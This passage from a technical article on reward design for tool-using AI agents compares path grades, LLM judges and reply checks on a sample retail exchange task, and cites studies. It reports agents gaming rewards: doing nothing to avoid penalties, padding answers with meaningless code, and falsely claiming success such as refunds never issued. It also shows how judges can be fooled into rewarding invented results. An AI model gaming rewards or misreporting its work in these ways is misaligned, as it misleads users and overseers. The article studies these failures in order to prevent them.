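| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Violations per run | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per run | about 13 | about 4 |

The agent trained with the penalty did more and broke fewer rules. But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would hinder an agent that usually succeeds.

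Agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome learned to do nothing, and task success fell to zero in every training run. In the jacket task, an agent that makes no calls breaks no rules. Li and Shi therefore advise developers to penalize specific actions rather than a lack of progress, and to reward the correct alternative. They also started training with a few scripted examples of compliant behavior, because a model can't be rewarded for something it never tries.

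### Which combinations put C below F

The next table compares four rewards on the jacket runs, with advantages in parentheses. The outcome is 1 if the green jacket is on the order and 0 if not. The sum weights the F1 grade and the outcome equally. The gate is 1 plus half the F1 grade when the outcome is right. The last column is the outcome, minus 0.5 if the agent makes the exchange before reading the policy. This simplifies Li and Shi's method to one score per run.

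| Run | Acceptable? | F1 grade alone | Sum | Gate on the outcome | Outcome minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1.00 (+0.89) | 1.00 (+0.62) | 1.50 (+0.52) | 1.0 (+0.65) |
| B | yes | 1.00 (+0.89) | 1.00 (+0.62) | 1.50 (+0.52) | 1.0 (+0.65) |
| C | no | 0.89 (−0.10) | 0.94 (+0.36) | 1.44 (+0.42) | 0.5 (−0.65) |
| D | no | 0.80 (−0.90) | 0.40 (−2.17) | 0 (−2.23) | 0 (−1.96) |
| E | no | 1.00 (+0.89) | 1.00 (+0.62) | 1.50 (+0.52) | 1.0 (+0.65) |
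| F | yes | 0.71 (−1.67) | 0.86 (−0.05) | 1.36 (+0.26) | 1.0 (+0.65) |

The sum and the gate both rank D last, but they leave C above F. C and F have the same outcome, so adding the outcome or gating on it keeps them in the order of their path grades, whatever the weights. Only the penalty ranks C below F, because it accounts for the rule that C breaks.

A different path grade can also correct the ranking. If $R_{\text{traj}}$ in EnvFactory's sum were only the fraction of reference calls that a run includes, F would score 1 and C would score 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.5$, F would stay ahead of C as long as its length penalty was less than 0.1.

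A more direct solution is to gate on membership in the acceptable set instead of on the outcome. Under the three conditions from earlier (identify the customer first, make all three lookups before the exchange, and make only the right exchange), C and D earn 0, A, B and E earn 1.50, and F earns 1.36. F's advantage is +0.55 and C's is −1.41. The grade now ranks only runs that meet the conditions, so a grading mistake can no longer put a forbidden run above a permitted one. None of these four groups tested this combination on agents. The gate also doesn't help with E, whose fault is in the reply.

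### When every run succeeds

A path grade may have more influence than its weight suggests. Li and Shi write the reward as $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome and $\Phi$ is the path score. The variance of the reward within a group is

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

If every run has the same outcome, only the middle term remains. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight $\beta$, just as it evened out small and large errors under ToolRL. In a group of three runs like A and one like F, F gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the path grade has a weight of 0.5 or 0.005, the same advantage it would get if it were the only run to fail the task.

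Grading the path can be useful when every run fails, because the path score gives the model something to learn from. Li and Shi tested this on theorem proving, where a program can verify each step of a proof. With credit for each verified step, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 rounds with credit for the outcome alone. On software repair, they proposed measuring progress by the share of tests passed. But the model made no partial progress, so all the runs in a group had the same score and the extra credit had no effect.

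When every run in a group succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation means that a preference the developer considered minor can determine the whole update. Such groups become more common as the agent improves. Some versions of GRPO skip this division, so the weight the developer gave the preference still affects the size of the update. A developer can also round the grade to remove small differences, for example by giving the same score to every run within a generous call budget.

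### Language models as judges of the path

Counting calls is easy for a program, but deciding whether a call was necessary often takes judgment. With TRACE, Kim and colleagues use a language model to grade runs without a reference trajectory. The program keeps an "evidence bank", a list of every tool call with its input and its result. The judge uses the bank for three grades:

- For efficiency, it reads the final answer and picks out the smallest set of entries needed to reach it. The grade is the size of that set divided by the number of entries in the bank.
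- For hallucination, it checks each piece of the agent's reasoning against the entries collected up to that point. The grade is the share of steps whose reasoning has no support there.
- For adaptivity, it checks whether the agent acknowledges a tool failure and works around it.

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on recorded solutions after varying the order of steps and inserting redundant calls, unsupported reasoning and tool failures. The table shows how often different models labeled the steps correctly as an ordinary LLM judge that reads the whole run, and with the evidence bank.

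| Judge | Efficiency, ordinary | Efficiency, with bank | Hallucination, ordinary | Hallucination, with bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.08% | 94.64% | 89.68% | 95.21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.45% | 94.24% | 94.42% | 95.40% |
| o3-mini | 90.24% | 94.09% | 94.68% | 94.69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.55% | 90.03% | 88.95% | 95.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.67% | 70.46% | 89.59% | 93.78% |

The bank helped most with spotting unnecessary calls. On a second dataset, where the judge had to count the redundant steps in a run exactly, the gain was under two points for all the larger models, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the bank. Inserted faults may also be easier to find than the ones agents make themselves, because the rest of the solution is clean.

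On the jacket task, TRACE's efficiency grade could penalize A for looking up the policy. F would score at most 5/9 = 0.56, since four of its nine entries are repeats. But the judge grades by the evidence needed to reach the answer, and the agent doesn't need the policy to know that a green jacket is coming. If the judge counts the policy lookup as unnecessary and the other four calls as necessary, A scores 0.80 and C scores 1. A judge that isn't given the shop's rules would then score an agent higher for breaking them. The hallucination check is more useful here, because it could catch E if the refund appears in the agent's reasoning before it appears in the reply.

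Unlike some simpler grades, Kim and colleagues' adaptivity grade also avoids penalizing an agent for tool failures it didn't cause. When Tian and colleagues scored example runs for supervised fine-tuning, one of their seven measures was the share of tool calls that succeeded. They had deliberately made 20% of the simulated calls fail, so an agent could lose points even if it recovered well.

A judge also has to recognize valid plans that differ from the reference. In a test for the Agent Planning Benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro judged 54 such plans and agreed with human reviewers on 50 of them (92.6%). Strict matching would have rejected all 54. But with so few plans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 82% to 98%. And because all the plans were valid, the test doesn't measure how often the judge would approve a bad one.

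### Judge error as a training signal

An evaluator can average out a judge's random mistakes over many runs, but training uses each individual grade, including its error. If the judge gives four equally good runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and nothing else in the reward differs, the last run gets an advantage of −1.73 and the model learns from a difference that doesn't exist. As with written sets, recurring errors do more harm than random ones, such as consistently lower grades for one valid kind of run.

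Xia and colleagues measured how much is lost by using a weaker judge. They trained the same agent with three different judges and compared each judge's ratings with human ratings on 200 runs.

| Judge | Agreement on plans | Agreement on steps | Agreement on outcomes | Accuracy of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY 2.0-Instruct | 91.2% | 94.5% | 88.7% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 46.5% |
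| Qwen3-8B | 83.5% | 88.0% | 78.5% | 44.1% |

Judges that agreed less with people produced less accurate agents. (A more detailed table in the paper gives 46.2% and 43.3% for the last two agents, without explaining the difference.) Even the weakest judge produced a more accurate agent than the earlier method, which reached 39.6%, so an imperfect judge can still be useful. The same judge also gave partial credit for wrong answers, so errors in grading the path don't account for all of the lost accuracy.

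These agreement rates come from a fixed sample, but training can produce new kinds of runs that a judge overrates, as happened with Froger and colleagues' agent. Li and Shi advise against using a learned judge to decide whether the agent followed the rules, because the agent can learn to fool it. A program that checks whether the policy lookup came before the exchange is much harder to fool. It can still contain a mistake, though, and someone has to write each rule by hand, which Li and Shi list as a limitation.

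A judge is easier to justify for questions that no simple rule can answer, such as whether a search was relevant. If it only ranks runs that have already passed the fixed checks, its errors can make the agent less efficient but can't reward a forbidden action.

### Whether a grade brings back a preferred path

A developer might object that a path grade still favors one kind of run, as comparing every run with run A did, but less openly. If the grade rewards short runs or a certain style of reasoning, training will push the agent toward the runs that score highest, and other acceptable runs will become rarer.

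Gong and colleagues' grade shows how this can happen. To label runs for training their scoring model, they first checked the answer and then combined three measures. The first, for confidence, was 0 if the text contained a word such as "maybe", "perhaps", "probably" or "recheck", and 1 if it didn't. The second lowered the score of runs longer than the shortest correct one, and the third lowered it for repeated text. An agent can score 1 for confidence by leaving out such words, without being any more certain. F would do badly on length and repetition, and if the agent wrote that it wanted to recheck the stock, it would also score 0 for confidence.

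The resulting agent wrote much shorter runs, averaging 251 tokens across nine benchmarks, compared with about 1,000 for Tool-Star, a similar method without the path grade. Its average accuracy was also higher, at 34.38% against 31.98%. These benchmarks use questions with known answers and don't test whether the agent rechecks something before an action it can't undo, which is where extra caution matters most.

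The objection is weaker against a grade that only counts calls. Unlike strict matching, the F1 grade gives a 1 to all twelve correct sequences that don't repeat a call, so the agent can still search by name or email and make the lookups in any order. Rewarding brevity discourages the infinitely many longer runs, but the developer has a reason to do that, because each extra call takes time and computing power. The developer has no similar reason to prefer an email search to a name search, or to penalize the word "perhaps".

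Some extra calls may be useful, as Abdelaziz and colleagues' results suggested, so the developer still has to decide which ones are worth making. If the shop wants the agent to check the stock again when only one green jacket is left, it can make the second check a separate sub-task. Then the longer run, with all six calls, scores 1, and a run without the second check scores 10/11 = 0.91.

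## Grading the final response

In run E, every tool call is right but the reply is false. An agent can also make the opposite mistake: it can tell the customer that green jackets are in stock without checking the stock, and happen to be right. A check of the final database misses both faults, so the reply needs its own score.

To assign that score, a scorer has to compare the reply with the tool results or the shop's records, because the wording alone can't distinguish A from D. In A, B, C, D and F, the agent tells the customer that a green jacket is coming, but in D this is false because the agent ordered a black one.

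### Four qualities of a reply

| Quality | Question | What a program can check | What needs a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the reply's claims true? | amounts, dates and item numbers, against the records | claims in free wording |
| Completeness | Does it cover everything the user asked? | whether required facts appear | whether an explanation answers the question |
| Faithfulness | Do the tool results support its claims? | whether a number appears in an earlier result, or a claimed action has a matching call | paraphrases and inferences |
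| Tone | Is it polite and professional? | length and banned words | nearly everything else |

Correctness and faithfulness usually go together, but an agent that repeats the stock list when it is out of date gives a faithful but wrong answer. Rewarding correctness alone would reinforce lucky guesses, which are correct without being faithful.

Cao and colleagues define faithfulness to data as a condition on every message:

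$$\text{data in the message at step } t \;\subseteq\; \text{tool results received up to step } t$$

If the agent promises a green jacket before checking the stock, the promise fails the condition even if the jacket is in stock.

Tone was the least informative quality. All three models that Cao and colleagues tested got perfect scores for it, although many of their successes had some other fault.

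Programs check numbers more reliably than sentences. Searching for a required fact doesn't catch E. Rejecting every reply that contains the word "refund" would catch it, but would also reject a reply that says no refund is due. A developer can instead have the agent fill in a form alongside its message, with fields for the item sent and the money owed. A program can then compare the fields with the records, though someone still has to check that the message agrees with the form.

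A judge also needs a category for each kind of fault. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an ordering agent for food and drink brands whose built-in judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalization. In 114 of 220 conversations, the judge's notes described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation. The judge marked 113 of these as brand voice faults. None of them caused a conversation to fail, because the pass-or-fail check didn't use the judge's scores.

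### Three verdicts and one reward

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, used separate verdicts to build a training reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search a large library for tools and call several at once. An LLM judge reads the task, the tool results and the final answer, then decides three things:

- Quality: does the answer correctly deliver everything the user asked for?
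- Faithfulness: do the tool results support the claims that the answer presents as coming from tools?
- Utility: do the tool results contain enough evidence for the task, whatever the answer says?

Each verdict is yes, partial or no, and partial counts as no. An answer that delivers three of four requested items therefore gets the same quality verdict as one that delivers none. The three verdicts together set the answer reward:

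| Quality | Faithfulness | Utility | Reward | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1.5 | complete and well supported |
| no | yes | yes | 0.5 | honest but incomplete |
| yes | yes | no | 0.5 | seems complete, but lacks evidence |
| yes or no | no | yes | 0 | had the evidence, but made unsupported claims |
| no | yes | no | −0.5 | honest report that the tools failed |
| yes or no | no | no | −0.5 | unsupported claims and too little evidence |

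Failing any verdict caps the reward at 0.5, and failing faithfulness caps it at 0. The reward is −0.5 if the agent gives no answer, or if it answers a request for information without any tool evidence. If the judge returns the combination in the third row, which is nearly contradictory, it grades the response once more.

With a judge that makes no mistakes, A, B, C and F would each earn 1.5 (an advantage of +0.70), E would earn 0 (−1.09) and D would earn −0.5 (−1.69). C gets full marks because the exchange went through and the customer never asked about the policy.

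The reward for the whole run also includes up to 0.1 for finding the tools on a reference list and up to 0.4 for calling them successfully. Runs B and C would each lose 0.08 if the list held the five tools from run A, because each fails to call one of them. B would lose it for a harmless name search and C for skipping the policy.

Yue and colleagues reward the agent's plans too, but they multiply that reward by the answer reward, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A good plan that ends in an unfaithful answer therefore earns nothing. They retrained the model without individual parts of the reward:

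| Reward | Success on ToolBench | Success on API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.66% | 24% |
| Plans rewarded whatever the answer | 40.56% | 20% |
| No reward for correct format | 44.21% | 14% |
| No reward for plans | 44.56% | 18% |

On ToolBench, rewarding plans regardless of the answer hurt performance more than not rewarding them at all. Yue and colleagues explain that a plan can be consistent and still leave out a tool the task needs. API-Bank has only 50 tasks, so a four-point difference there amounts to two tasks.

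None of these variants replaced the three verdicts with a single one, so we can't tell how much separating them helps. The benchmarks don't measure false claims directly. A GPT-4.1 judge decides success on ToolBench, and API-Bank's scoring program compares the agent's calls with recorded ones.

Yue and colleagues tested the training judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on 100 runs. The verdicts matched the labels in 89% of runs for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility. All three verdicts were therefore right in at most 81% of runs, and in as few as 53% if no run had more than one mistake. Some mistakes don't change the reward, since quality doesn't affect it once a response fails on faithfulness.

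### True answers reached improperly

Utility measures whether the evidence was sufficient. *GroundEval* also checks whether the agent was entitled to use it. Suppose someone asks whether an employee could have known by March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. The agent finds a report dated March 12 and answers yes. Even if the employee did know, the report didn't exist on March 5. *GroundEval* calls a true answer with this fault "state-invalid correct".

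A program scores the agent's structured answer and its log of tool calls separately, then combines them:

$$S = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{traj}})(1-v)^2$$

Here $v$ is the rate of violations, such as opening a file that the person in question couldn't access. If half the calls are violations, the score falls to a quarter. The weights for the answer and the path depend on the type of question: 0.4 and 0.6 for what someone could have known, 0.5 each for cause and effect, and 0.3 and 0.7 for whether something failed to happen.

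The paper describes three runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a simulated company:

- Asked whether a colleague was involved in creating a page on a certain day, the agent said no such page existed. It never opened the page that would have proved it wrong. It scored 0 for the answer, 0.273 for the path and 0.191 overall.
- Asked whether a human-resources employee could have known about a design discussion, the agent said yes because she had attended a meeting with the people involved. But her role had no access to the transcripts that recorded the discussion. The agent committed seven access violations and scored 0.230.
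- Asked whether an incident had led to contact with an outside company, the agent opened the incident's ticket but not the message thread listed there, which connected the two. It said there was no link and scored 0.350.

Two other language models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, rated the reply about the missing page at 0.90 and 0.85. They were given only the question and the reply, not the log of which pages the agent had opened. This case is a good reason to give a judge the log, but it doesn't show that a judge with the log would have failed.

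All three answers were also wrong, so none shows a true answer reached improperly. The experiment gives little evidence of how common such answers are, because the agent rarely got anything right. Its average answer score ranged from 0.06 to 0.36 across the three kinds of question, and on two of them it did better without any tools. The second case also seems to contain a mistake. Its score of 0.230 is 0.6 × 0.384, the weighted path score, with no deduction for the seven violations.

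For the jacket task, a developer could list the policy lookup as a required check. C would then lose points on its path score, since there is nothing wrong with its reply.

### How often judges believe a false ending

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked at 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 that failed, 36% ended with the agent falsely claiming success, for example by reporting a refund it never issued. The share was nearly half on the airline and retail tasks. It was only 3% on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result, though those tasks differ in other ways too.

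Advani then gave five LLM judges a sample of runs and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones. No judge got an AUROC above 0.64 under any of the instructions tried, where 0.5 is chance. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, and the same judge got 0.58 with the message included. Three judges also rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome.

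These figures overstate how often judges err on ordinary runs, because a false success is the failure that looks most like a success. The judges were also older models, but newer ones make similar mistakes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with test results and found that GPT-6 Sol accepted an average of 36.7% of failed runs, while a Gemini model and GPT-5 mini accepted about 60%. The judges accepted a larger share of failed runs from more capable agents, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.90. Those runs didn't involve replies to customers, so the rates may not carry over. The trend is still worrying for training, because the agent improves while the judge usually stays the same.

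A much simpler program, which classifies runs by the words and phrases they contain, did better on Advani's data, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. If people review the 10% of runs rated most suspicious, they find 72% of the false successes using this classifier, compared with 13% using the best judge. The classifier needs examples from the same kind of business, since its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it was moved between airline and retail. It would also make a poor reward, because an agent could learn to avoid the telltale phrases and keep making false claims.

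### A judge as the training reward

There is little direct evidence on what happens when the reward comes from a judge that grades replies. In the closest experiment, reported in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a phone-operating agent four times and changed only the source of the reward. But their judges read whole runs, mostly as screenshots.

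| Source of the reward | Agreement with human labels | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% |

The rule-based program also scored the final tests, which favors the agent trained on it. That doesn't affect the comparison among the three language models, where the most accurate judge produced the best agent. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but a larger share of the runs that Qwen accepted were failures (19.8%, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.2). This fits the idea that false acceptances do more damage, but the evidence is weak because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks by the end of training.

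Froger and colleagues' agent is a clearer case of an agent exploiting a judge of its replies. It passed a text comparison by filling its answers with meaningless code.

The reward from Yue and colleagues could lead to the same problem. When the tools fail, it gives −0.5 to both an honest report and an invented answer. Suppose three runs in a group report the failure and one invents a result. If the judge detects the invention, all four runs get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If the judge accepts the invented result but still rates the evidence as thin, that run gets 0.5. Its advantage is then +1.73, and each honest run's is −0.58. An invented answer can therefore score higher than an honest report but never lower, so even a judge that is rarely fooled would gradually teach the agent to invent results.

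The judge is told that every task can be completed, presumably so that the agent can't earn credit by giving up. A developer could still discourage giving up while scoring an honest failure slightly above an invented success. Training could also include some impossible tasks, where an honest refusal earns full marks.

### Requiring both a truthful reply and permitted calls

Even a perfect judge of replies would accept C, because its reply is true, complete and polite, and the result of the exchange call supports it. Any path that leads to such a reply passes response scoring.

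If the agent in C had added that the policy allows the exchange, a faithfulness check would have failed the reply, because the agent never read the policy. But the easiest way to pass is to leave that sentence out. The shop could require every reply to quote the relevant rule, but this would lengthen messages just to check something the log of calls already shows.

It is simpler to test the calls and the reply separately. For the calls, we can reuse the three conditions from earlier (customer first, all lookups before the exchange, only the right exchange). The reply passes if it tells the customer which jacket is coming and all its claims are true and supported by the tool results. Without the first requirement, an agent could pass by saying nothing. A run earns 1 if both the calls and the reply pass, and 0 otherwise.

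| Run | Calls pass? | Reply passes? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1 | +1 |
| B | yes | yes | 1 | +1 |
| C | no | yes | 0 | −1 |
| D | no | no | 0 | −1 |
| E | yes | no | 0 | −1 |
| F | yes | yes | 1 | +1 |

This selects exactly the three acceptable runs. The run that falsely promises a refund had an advantage of +0.71 when only the calls counted. It now has an advantage of −1, as does the run that skips the policy.

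The combination also limits the damage a bad judge can do. A program can check the calls, so C and D fail even if the judge passes their replies. Only E's result depends on the judge. If the judge misses the refund, E's advantage goes back to +0.71. It's therefore worth having a program check any money the agent promises, even if a judge reads the rest.
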